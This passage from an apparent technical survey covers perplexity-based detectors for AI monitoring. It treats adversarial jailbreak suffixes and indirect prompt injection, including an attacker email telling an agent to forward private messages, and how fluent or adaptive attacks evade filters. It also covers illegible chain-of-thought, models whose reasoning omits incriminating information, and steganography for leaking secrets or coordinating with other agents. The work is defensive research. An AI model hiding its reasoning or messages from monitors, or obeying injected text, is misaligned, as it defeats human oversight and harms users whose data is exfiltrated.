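The odds that a random output is bad are 1 to 9,999. An alarm from this detector multiplies those odds by 90, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, raising them to about 1 to 111. To reach even odds, the evidence would have to multiply them by 9,999, which is a log-likelihood ratio of 9.2 nats between the bad and the benign distributions.

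AUROC can hide all of this because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones no operator would accept. On one of the voice-assistant datasets, Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.917, but it had to flag 38% of the normal requests to catch 95% of the anomalies. At those rates, the million outputs would produce 95 real alarms and about 384,000 false ones. On one of the spam datasets, plain likelihood and the ratio had nearly the same AUROC, 0.964 and 0.960, but at 95% detection the ratio produced three times as many false alarms. Anyone judging a detector should ask for its detection rate at a false-alarm rate the reviewers could handle.

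A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can still be useful as a first filter, because it cuts a million outputs to about 10,000. Suppose 100 of the million are bad and the detector catches 90 of them. If a slower second check, such as a stronger model reading the full transcript, also caught 90% of the bad outputs it received, with 1% false alarms, it would leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes. Two checks based on likelihood would probably both flag the same harmless checksums and foreign-language documents, so the second check should rely on a different kind of evidence.

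## Screening text for adversarial suffixes

Perplexity detectors are an established way to screen text for adversarial suffixes. These are strings that a program finds by optimization and an attacker appends to a request, usually to make a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. The earliest suffixes looked like random typing, and a simple perplexity threshold caught nearly all of them. Attackers then made the strings more fluent, and researchers built more elaborate filters.

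### Why optimized strings tend to be gibberish

A program searching for a suffix tries many changes to a string and keeps those that make the desired response more probable. The objective does not favor readable text unless the designer adds a term for readability. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) observe in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that unconstrained searches typically produce gibberish.

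By a rough count, readable text makes up a tiny fraction of all possible token strings. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary English has an entropy of 3 nats per token, only about e^60 of those, or 10^26, are typical English. So unless the strings that work as adversarial suffixes are very heavily concentrated among the readable ones, almost all of them will be unreadable, and a search that ignores readability will end on an unreadable one.

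Adversarial suffixes found by an optimizer have very high log-loss. Tokens drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 have an average log-loss of at least 10.8 nats under any model that uses that vocabulary, because that is the entropy of the uniform distribution. An optimizer does not choose tokens uniformly, but the strings it finds often come close to this level.

### How the strings reach agents

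A chatbot usually receives an adversarial suffix from its user, but an agent can also encounter one in text it retrieves. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes a typical case. A user asks the agent to summarize recent emails, one of which comes from an attacker and contains instructions to forward the user's private messages. If the attack works, the agent forwards them with its email tool. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, is possible because current models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. Attackers can also place instructions in web pages, shared calendar entries and messages from other agents.

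An agent that quotes an email in a summary, or forwards it to a second agent, can copy an adversarial string from the email into its own output. A filter can therefore check both the text an agent receives and the text it produces.

A filter that looks for injected text has to score the retrieved documents instead of using them only as context. It should score each one separately from the rest of the transcript, because a repeat of a string already in the reference model's context would have a very low log-loss.

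### The perplexity of the whole prompt

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 machine-generated attack prompts based on 67 harmful requests, 79 human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the machine-generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200 except some that still had the search's placeholder suffix, a row of exclamation marks.

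Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, where one rare token dominates the average. They often contained foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols.

Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on two inputs, a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. Length helped because the attack prompts were fairly long, each consisting of a complete request followed by a long suffix, while many of the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks and gives more weight to detection. The classifier scored 94.2%, while a threshold on perplexity alone scored 87.2% at its best setting (about 1,000) and 83.3% at 400.

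The test set included about 26,000 ordinary prompts. Judging by the published scores, the threshold of 400 falsely flagged roughly 260 of them, the threshold of 1,000 a few dozen, and the classifier about one. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which were in ordinary prose and had perplexity in the normal range.

The low false-alarm rate may not carry over to other text, because the classifier relied partly on the lengths of these particular attacks. Among the attack prompts, perplexity fell as length increased, and the way perplexity is computed can produce that pattern by itself. Suppose a request has r tokens with a log-loss of 3 nats each, and a suffix has 20 tokens at 10 nats each. The mean log-loss of the whole prompt is then

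(3r + 200) / (r + 20) = 3 + 140 / (r + 20).

The mean is 7 nats per token (a perplexity of about 1,100) with a 15-token request and 4.75 nats (a perplexity of about 116) with a 60-token request, even though the suffix is equally improbable in both cases. A classifier trained on short requests learns where those with suffixes fall on the chart, but a long document with the same suffix falls somewhere else.

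### Dilution and windows

An agent's inputs are often much longer than a chatbot prompt. If the same 20-token suffix follows 480 tokens of ordinary text, the mean log-loss rises from 3 nats to only 3.28, and the perplexity from about 20 to about 27. Many harmless emails would score higher. But a 20-token window covering only the suffix has a mean log-loss of 10 nats and a perplexity of about 22,000.

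A windowed filter divides the text into short stretches, computes the mean log-loss of each and uses the highest. If the windows do not overlap and the suffix is split evenly between two of them, each has a mean of only 6.5 nats, or a perplexity of about 665. A window that moves forward one token at a time avoids this problem without extra runs of the reference model. Long windows still average the suffix with the ordinary text around it, while very short ones give any rare word a high score.

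Jain and colleagues tested a whole-prompt filter and a filter with 10-token windows on five chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, using each model to score its own input. They set the thresholds at the highest score of any prompt in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so that the requests alone would not trigger the filters. The whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% of the optimized attacks on any model, and the windowed filter missed none. Because the requests were short, they diluted the suffixes' effect on the whole-prompt score only slightly, so the windows had little to correct.

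On ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the whole-prompt filter raised false alarms on an average of 6.3% of prompts and the windowed filter on 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting about one in ten legitimate requests untenable. They suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses, such as having a second model paraphrase the request, which tends to destroy a suffix while keeping the meaning of ordinary text.

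A longer text has more windows and so more chances for a false alarm, just as a longer run has more tool calls that could each raise one. The threshold should therefore be set using complete harmless documents of the kind and length that the agent reads.

Attacks optimized for fluency weaken these filters: in Jain and colleagues' tests, almost all such attacks could pass the whole-prompt filter, and about 20% passed the windowed one. But by that point the attacks worked about as well as the harmful request with no suffix at all. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of optimizing text, and noted that better optimizers might change the result. (The section "Training a model against its own detector" deals with models that face this kind of optimization during training.)

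### Labeling individual tokens

A fixed-length window cannot match the length of every adversarial string. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead labels each token as ordinary or adversarial, using the fact that adversarial tokens tend to occur in unbroken runs.

Their method gives each token two log-losses. One comes from a language model, which can be as small as the smallest GPT-2, and represents ordinary text. The other comes from a uniform distribution over printable characters and represents adversarial text. The method then finds the labeling that minimizes

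total log-loss under the chosen labels + λ × (number of changes of label) + μ × (number of adversarial tokens).

The λ term discourages isolated labels by penalizing each change of label, and μ reflects how rare adversarial tokens are. Suppose the uniform distribution gives every token a log-loss of 8 nats, λ is 10 and μ is zero. Labeling a single surname at 12 nats in the middle of an email as adversarial would reduce the loss by 4 nats, but the two changes of label would add a penalty of 20, so the method labels it ordinary. Labeling a run of 20 tokens at 10 nats each as adversarial reduces the loss by 40 nats and adds a penalty of at most 20, so the method marks the run. If one token inside that run is a common word at 4 nats, labeling it ordinary would reduce the loss by 4 nats but add a penalty of 20, so the method marks it as adversarial too.

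In effect, this is a likelihood-ratio test with an explicit guess at the anomaly distribution. Hu and colleagues also offer a version that gives each token a probability of being adversarial instead of a yes-or-no label. Both versions need one pass of the language model, followed by computation that grows linearly with the length of the text. A reviewer can view the result as a heat map, and a program could remove the marked span and let the agent read the rest. The uniform distribution is a poor guess for fluent suffixes, which are generally more likely under the language model than under the uniform distribution. In those cases, the method will label the suffix ordinary.

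### A filter built from pairs of tokens

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the neural reference model with a table of how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurred in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forum posts. The probability of a token is the number of times it followed the previous token, divided by the number of times the previous token occurred. They added one to every pair's count so that pairs missing from the data would not have zero probability.

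The filter computes perplexity over a rolling window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs of adjacent tokens. It rejects a text if any window has a perplexity of 38,276 or more, which is a mean log-loss of about 10.6 nats per pair. This threshold lets through 99.9% of ordinary held-out text. Suppose three of the seven pairs in a window never occurred in the data, although the first token of each occurred a billion times. Each of these three pairs has a log-loss of about 20.7 nats. If the other four have 5 nats each, the mean is 11.7 nats, and the filter rejects the text.

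The false-alarm rate depended heavily on language. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests from a standard set of harmful prompts and recorded how many the filter rejected, with no suffix attached:

| Language | Rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| Chinese | 0.0% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Turkish | 17.3% |
| Spanish | 26.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| French | 37.7% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |

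They describe the rates for most of the grammatically simpler languages as low, but an email agent that blocked more than a third of French messages would be unusable in France. The counts came from text that was officially all English, so a deployment in other languages would need its own counts and thresholds.

When attackers had not prepared for the filter, it reduced the success rate to nearly zero for two attacks that optimize a string token by token. It had little effect on three attacks designed to produce fluent text, though these were much less successful even without the filter. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted all five attacks to the filter. Averaged over ten models, the strongest attack succeeded 89% of the time without the filter and 82% when adapted to it. A stricter threshold kept this attack's success rate to around 25% on Llama 2 7B, but it rejected 5% of ordinary text,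 far more than the original threshold did.

These results conflict with the more hopeful reading of Jain and colleagues' experiments. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the earlier attacks failed because they were weak. On Llama 2 7B, with 50 requests, the strongest attack succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% of the time with either the pair-count filter or a windowed filter that used the model's own perplexity. The attack on the second filter needed about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues think such filters give a false sense of security, whereas Jain and colleagues had argued that a defense is worth having if it greatly increases the effort an attack requires. Both views can be right, because the extra effort may deter someone who needs a new string for each victim but matters much less if one string works on thousands of agents.

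Before any adaptation, the strongest attack relied heavily on unseen pairs against Llama 2 7B, but used pairs that were much more natural against Llama 3.1 8B. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the newer model's safety training may have included gibberish attacks. If so, a detection rate measured with attacks on one model may be too high for attacks on another.

### Google's tests on Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on text injected into an agent's data. The agent could read and send email or read and update calendar entries, and earlier conversation contained a private detail, such as a passport number. An attack succeeded if the agent used a tool to send the detail to the attacker. One of their automated attacks produced strings of unreadable tokens, and two others produced instructions in natural language.

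The filter scored only the retrieved email, with a threshold based on harmless emails. For the unreadable attack, the results were:

| Model under attack | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with attacks developed on Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.6% |

Shi and colleagues tried several window lengths and found that 20 tokens worked best. That window detected 81% of attacks with no false alarms, and 90.5% with false alarms on 0.5% of harmless emails.

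The filter performed poorly on the readable attacks, whose instructions contained no significant jumps in perplexity. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues considered even 1% high. If attacks were rare, most alarms at that rate would be false, by the base-rate calculation in the previous section.

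Training has since reduced the need for a perplexity filter in the cases where it works. The filter would mostly stop attacks that Gemini 2.5 already resists, because Google trained that model on examples of injected instructions paired with safe responses. The unreadable attack's success rate fell from 74.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 in the email scenario, and from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario. The strongest readable attack's rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email scenario, but only from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar scenario.

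The most effective of the defenses that Shi and colleagues compared used a separate model to judge whether the agent's proposed tool call was plausible given the user's request, without looking at the injected text. A call that sends an email is implausible if the user asked for a summary of one. Scoring an action with only the user's request as context relies on the same idea. This approach fails when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, for example when the user has asked the agent to forward some emails and the attacker changes the recipient.

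### Detecting a lasting change

A fluent suffix may raise the scores slightly over dozens of tokens without ever producing a window with an extreme score. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from the 1950s, to look for such a lasting shift.

Their detector uses the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each position, not the log-loss of the token that follows. It takes the median entropy over the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the developer gives the model, as the baseline. It also estimates the usual spread around that median. For each token of the user's message, it subtracts the baseline from the entropy and divides by the spread to give a standardized value Zt. It then keeps a running total,

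Wt = max(0, Wt−1 + Zt − k),

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The constant k, called the slack, is subtracted at every step so that small fluctuations do not accumulate. In the main experiments k was zero.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues show examples for Llama 2 7B with the threshold h set to 43.9. If a suffix keeps the entropy one unit of spread above the baseline, the running total reaches this threshold after 44 tokens. An isolated jump of five units adds only 5 to the total, which shrinks again when later tokens fall below the baseline. The total climbed abruptly under the older gibberish attacks and gradually under the fluent ones. The last point at which the total was zero is an estimate of where the suffix begins.

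Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed the benchmark to make whole-prompt perplexity useless. It contained 1,012 attack prompts from five families, most of them designed for fluency, and 1,012 harmless prompts, half of them from a multilingual set of questions. They chose the harmless prompts to match the fluent attacks' distribution of perplexities. The table compares the new detector with the best of five window lengths for each model. F1 is like F2 but gives equal weight to the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real.

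| Model | Whole prompt, AUROC | Best window, F1 | Best window, AUROC | Sequential, F1 | Sequential, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

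The sequential method recovers much of the signal that whole-prompt perplexity loses, but so do windows, and on several models the difference between the two is small. The F1 scores look better than they are because half the prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.67. The sequential detector located suffixes more precisely. On Llama 2 7B, 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks where it raised the alarm inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windows, depending on their length.

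Most of the improvement came from keeping a running total, not from using entropy. On Llama 2 7B, a running total of log-loss had an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a running total of entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. A builder who can calibrate log-loss on harmless text may do better with log-loss. The z score from the previous section might do worse, because it subtracts the model's entropy at each position and could cancel the shift that this detector accumulates.

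The sequential method raises too many false alarms to be used alone. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B with 724 attacks and about 800 harmless prompts, it detected 84% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 29% of the harmless prompts. A filter using 15-token windows detected 82%, with 37% false alarms. When the harmless prompts had about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, the sequential method still detected 84%, with 18% false alarms, while the windowed filter flagged almost everything. This is the sequential method's clearest advantage, and it could matter for agents that read technical or multilingual text.

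The sequential method lost its advantage over windows on unfamiliar attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold using all but one family of attacks and tested on the family they had left out. With k at zero, the average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49 for the sequential method and between 0.47 and 0.51 for windows. These scores are lower partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts, but they suggest that some of the earlier lead came from tuning on the same kinds of attack as those in the test.

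The method saves some computation when used as a first filter. Alshaalan and Rodrigues placed it in front of Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, and ran both on 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. At one setting, 42% of the prompts skipped Llama Guard. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, and the share of flagged prompts that were attacks rose from 77% to 81%.

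An agent's inputs would be harder to screen. The experiments covered only suffixes at the end of a user's message, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave injected text in retrieved documents to future work. Length is one obstacle, because the running total can rise by chance on harmless text. If the text's standardized entropies vary independently around zero with a spread of one, the total reaches 43.9 after about 1,900 tokens on average. A positive k prevents this, but with k at 0.5 the detector did worse than windows on both Vicuna models. Retrieved documents also contain legitimate changes in entropy, such as when an email switches from prose to a list of names or a block of code, and these look the same in a running total as the start of a suffix.

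## Checking written reasoning that has become hard to read

Most agents write out their reasoning before they act. Developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of planned misbehavior. This monitoring only works if a person or another model can read the text. Models trained with RL sometimes write passages that people struggle to follow. When a model's reasoning moves away from ordinary human language during training, researchers call it "language drift".

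Mild drift resembles office jargon. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. The paper also reproduces a passage of GPT-5's reasoning, found by the evaluation group METR, that has no apparent meaning and includes the line "Ear illusions." When OpenAI published excerpts from the reasoning of some misbehaving agents, it added plain-language translations (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

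### Disputed evidence from DeepSeek-R1

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) reported gibberish within otherwise valid reasoning. Removing the illegible parts considerably reduced accuracy, and Sullivan and Koller infer from this that the models could still use those parts.

One of Jose's experiments gave the open model DeepSeek-R1 100 difficult science questions, three times each, and had GPT-4o grade the reasoning, with higher grades for less legible text. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated it for *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, using a different company's servers to run the model:

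| | Original provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility grade | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses graded 5 or higher | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Responses graded 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

In the rerun, the gibberish nearly vanished and accuracy rose, so the original provider had probably set the model up badly. In the original data, 71% of the responses graded 7 or higher had wrong answers. Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but he still thinks the models got some use out of illegible text. That could be true even if readable reasoning would have helped them more. The removal test cannot rule out that possibility, because it only compares results with and without a passage.

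A sudden rise in log-loss can come from a faulty server. To check, a builder can score the text with a copy of the agent that is known to run correctly. If the text is very improbable even under the agent's own weights, training probably didn't produce it.

### Current models

Server faults are not the only cause of illegible reasoning. Sullivan and Koller report that *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) also found unreadable text in frontier models' reasoning.

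Reasoning can also become less useful to a monitor while staying readable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganographic reasoning, which is hidden inside innocent-looking text (see "Looking for messages hidden in ordinary text"). Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still legible. A detector of strange text would miss this kind of decline because leaving information out doesn't produce strange text.

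### A definition of drift

Sullivan and Koller treat a model π as a probability distribution over pairs of a reasoning text z and an answer y, given a prompt x. They compare it with an idealized distribution of human language, P, which nobody can compute. The language drift of π is

LD(π) = the average over prompts x of KL( P(z, y | x) || π(z, y | x) ).

Drift is the divergence from human language to the model, so it is large when the model almost never writes things that people do write. A likelihood detector instead scores the model's own text. With P as the reference model, the detector's average score would be the model's entropy plus the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π||P).

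Drift and log-loss can give opposite results. Suppose people choose equally between two phrasings of a step, and a model uses the first 99.9% of the time. The drift is 2.76 nats, yet every step is readable and has a log-loss of 0.69 nats, the same as the human average. Suppose instead that a model writes like a person in 99 responses out of 100 and produces gibberish in the other. Its drift is at most 0.01 nats, although the gibberish response would have a very high log-loss.

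### Why outcome-based RL permits drift

The first theorem concerns RL with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Sullivan and Koller treat a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. They prove that the drift at the end of such a run has no upper limit.

The proof's example uses a strange model that responds to each prompt with the reasoning text least likely in human language, followed by the best answer. A series of models then mixes the starting model with this strange one, giving the strange one more weight each time. The reward never falls, because the answers only improve. The probability of every other reasoning text shrinks towards zero, so the divergence from human language grows without limit.

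This shows that the reward does not prevent drift, but it does not show that training will cause it. A KL penalty limits drift. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has coefficient β, the optimal policy gives every response at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under the starting model. Its drift can therefore exceed the starting model's by at most 1/β nats per response, which is 10 nats when β is 0.1 and 1,000 when β is 0.001. Some developers now train with no penalty.

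Sullivan and Koller's second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning keeps drift below a fixed bound. The training examples contain reasoning as well as answers, and they assume that every text has some probability of appearing among these examples. A model that gave some human text almost no probability would therefore have a higher training loss.

The bound may be far too high to be useful in practice. It grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. If each token of a 1,000-token text is half as likely in the training data as in human language, that largest ratio is at least 2^1000. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular fine-tuning run may drift more than an RL run on the same task.

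### Does limiting drift limit performance?

Sullivan and Koller are right in their third theorem that, whatever limit a developer puts on drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward. But the theorem's proof does not support their conclusion that developers cannot keep reasoning monitorable on the hardest tasks without losing performance.

The proof starts from the policy with the highest possible reward, which always gives the most likely correct answer and so assigns every other answer a probability of zero. People sometimes give other answers, so the KL divergence from human language to this policy is infinite. Any model with finite drift therefore earns less than the maximum reward, and mixing in a little of the optimal policy raises its reward. If the model was the best one within the drift limit, the improved version must exceed the limit.

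All of this drift can lie in the answers. By the chain rule, the divergence for a prompt splits into two parts:

KL( P(z) || π(z) ) + the average over z drawn from P of KL( P(y | z) || π(y | z) ).

Suppose a model's reasoning has exactly the human distribution, so the first part is zero, and that people answer correctly 60% of the time after any given reasoning text. The drift then depends on how often the model answers incorrectly, even though the reasoning is equally readable at every error rate. The drift is 1.2 nats if the model errs 1% of the time, 4.9 nats if it errs once in a million answers, and infinite if it never errs.

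Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can occur entirely in the answers, but argue that this still counts as language drift. On a task that people usually get wrong, most human reasoning leads to a wrong answer. If a model kept writing such reasoning but then answered correctly, it would have to be using the words in a new sense.

A model can change its reasoning and stay readable, which that argument does not account for. Suppose one human attempt in 100 succeeds, and a model writes only the kind of solution found in successful attempts. Its drift is infinite by the definition, because it never writes the other 99, but a person could follow every line. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π||P), is only ln 100, or 4.6 nats for the whole response. The theorem shows that the best policy cannot reproduce human mistakes, but such a policy can still write clearly.

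There is some evidence of a trade-off between readability and performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early RL-trained model, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a training term that discouraged this improved readability but somewhat reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller cite this result in support of their third theorem, which they have not yet tested experimentally. However, they doubt that language mixing is drift, since bilingual people do it too.

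### An experiment with small models

Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift is a side effect of learning to do something new. If the base model can already solve a task some of the time, RL can strengthen what works. Otherwise, RL has to find new behavior, and nothing in the reward keeps that behavior in ordinary language.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model using RL with five random seeds and supervised fine-tuning with five more, for 30 runs in all.

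Since nobody can compute the human distribution, they measured legibility instead. They cut off each reasoning text at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then guessed the answer from each fragment without seeing the question. A guess counted as a success if it matched the original model's final answer, whether or not that answer was right. In a second test, the guesses came from models from the other training runs with the same base model and training method.

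In the table, base accuracy counts a response as correct if its first or last answer is correct, because the base models often answered the question and then made up more questions. The last two columns give the area between the RL and fine-tuning legibility curves, and a negative number means the RL-trained models' reasoning was less legible.

| Model | Base accuracy | After RL | After fine-tuning | Legibility to other models | Legibility to sibling runs |
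|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

RL made reasoning less legible than fine-tuning did for Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after answering. The direction of each difference stayed the same when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. They also confirmed that the models used their reasoning, since substituting the reasoning from another problem made the original answer much less likely.

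The low legibility between sibling runs of Llama and Gemma suggests that each RL run changed the model's reasoning in a different way. If so, training a model on the same task as the agent may not make it better at reading the agent's reasoning. But the comparison between RL and fine-tuning favors fine-tuning, because all the fine-tuned runs imitated the same written solutions.

The results fit the hypothesis, but only one of the three models, Qwen, already knew the task, and it may differ from the others in other ways. The legibility measure also depends on the order of a text's steps. A solution that restates the facts first and calculates at the end gives a reader less useful information by the halfway point, even if every sentence is clear.

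The published examples are all fairly readable. In one, an RL-trained Llama model was asked what it costs to groom a dog. It first called the $100 grooming fee "the total cost of the dog", then reached the right answer. Log-loss is a poor test for this kind of drift. The words are common and the sentences repetitive, so a reference model would probably assign them a low loss.

### Strange text that does no work

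Very improbable text can also be harmless filler. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project in the SPAR research program, applied RL to small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Some runs used an entropy bonus and an unusually high sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common. In these runs, the models' reasoning filled up with code fragments and words from many languages, while accuracy on GSM8K rose or held steady. The calculation was still there in plain English between the fragments in nearly every case, and the models seemed to have learned to ignore the filler.

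Some of the same odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds. This overlap contrasts with the separate directions that Sullivan and Koller inferred, though the high temperature was a different and less realistic pressure.

The project also reversed the KL penalty, rewarding models for moving away from the reference model. The models often solved the problem legibly and then added long strings of random or repeated characters. Log-loss would flag the random characters but miss most of the repetition.

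Rewarding short responses did not produce a useful private shorthand either. After a short training run, models asked for about 10 tokens still wrote around 270. A longer run with a 50-token budget mostly taught the model to hit the length exactly and stop doing useful calculations.

### Scoring reasoning by its likelihood

*JudgeRLVR* (2026) measured the perplexity of reasoning directly, using a fixed fine-tuned model to score ten outputs at each step of RL training, and treated changes in perplexity as shifts in style. This method takes little compute and can show that a model's writing is changing. However, RL can lower perplexity, as in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, so a drop doesn't prove that the reasoning has stayed close to human language.

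Panfilov and colleagues used seven models to score the reasoning that many models produced on the same 120 programming problems. Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had relatively high average perplexity under all seven scoring models, which makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one of them. But terse notes, unusual vocabulary and real gibberish can all raise perplexity, and the paper calls it a coarse metric.

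The score also depends on what makes a passage hard to read. If the reference model knows Chinese, a passage in Chinese may score high only at the start, even though a reviewer who reads only English can't understand any of it. Random tokens score high throughout. A familiar word used with a new meaning may not raise the score at all. Anyone using log-loss to find unreadable reasoning should compare the scores with readers' ratings of the same passages.

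### Legibility tests

A legibility test directly measures whether a reader can follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade reasoning from 0 (totally unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow and entirely in the user's language). Reasoning can score 4 even if it is confused or mistaken. They graded only reasoning that came with correct answers to hard problems, where the model being tested probably needed its reasoning.

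To test the grader, researchers deliberately damaged good reasoning by encoding it, rewriting it in an invented language, replacing its words with nonsense, or switching languages every few words. The undamaged text scored close to 100% of the maximum, and the damaged versions scored between 0% and 50%. Real reasoning from five models scored between 97.3% (Qwen3 235B) and 99.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

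DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2%, which agrees with the second provider's results. But grading only correct answers would also have excluded most of the worst gibberish in Jose's data. An average can also hide rare failures, so a monitor needs the grade of each response or passage. A model that wrote gibberish in one response out of 100 and perfect prose in the rest would score 99%.

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers calibrate the grader against human ratings and publish average scores on this scale for each type of task. They found that Google DeepMind already reports legibility this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic use other definitions and measures.

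The grader can be wrong too. Jose had heard that GPT-4o marked some reasoning as illegible when it was only hard to follow, and *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes further limits of using models as judges. *CLORE* (2026) uses three commercial models to estimate the share of a response that is illegible or irrelevant, then averages their estimates to reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. Under this measure, clear but irrelevant text counts against a model as much as gibberish does.

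Other tests measure what a reader can do with the text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests how well weaker models can finish a task when given incomplete reasoning. Across 85,000 reasoning texts from 12 models, those from the highest-performing and most efficient models helped the weaker models least. The measure also indicated, to some extent, whether a weak monitor could verify the reasoning in math and logic problems, but less so in problems that depended on facts. This is a concern for anyone who plans to monitor a strong agent with a cheaper model.

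Reasoning can pass a legibility test even if a monitor can't tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a response affected the outcome, then tried to identify the important steps from the text alone. This worked reasonably well for incorrect responses but hardly at all for correct ones.

### Responding to a flag

A high log-loss in an agent's reasoning means the text is unusual and may be hard to read. It is weak evidence of deception, because drift, filler and server faults can also cause it without any intent to hide. If deception is very rare, nearly all flagged responses will be honest, even when deceptive ones are ten times as likely to be flagged.

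After ruling out a server fault, a reviewer can test whether the flagged passage is legible. If it is, the reviewer can assess its content. If it isn't, the reviewer can check whether the agent used it by having the agent continue several times with and without the passage and comparing the results. A clear difference suggests encoded reasoning, which the agent can use but readers can't follow, though this can arise without any attempt to conceal. Reviewers then have to judge the agent's actions without relying on its explanation. Penalizing the agent for unreadable text is a separate decision with its own risks, which are covered in "Training a model against its own detector".

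## Looking for messages hidden in ordinary text

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something ordinary so that observers do not suspect the message exists. An agent could use it to leak a password in an email, coordinate with another agent, or work through a plan that its monitor would flag. Because the text can look normal, a detector of unusual text has much less evidence to use, and sometimes none.

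### Three behaviors and their scores

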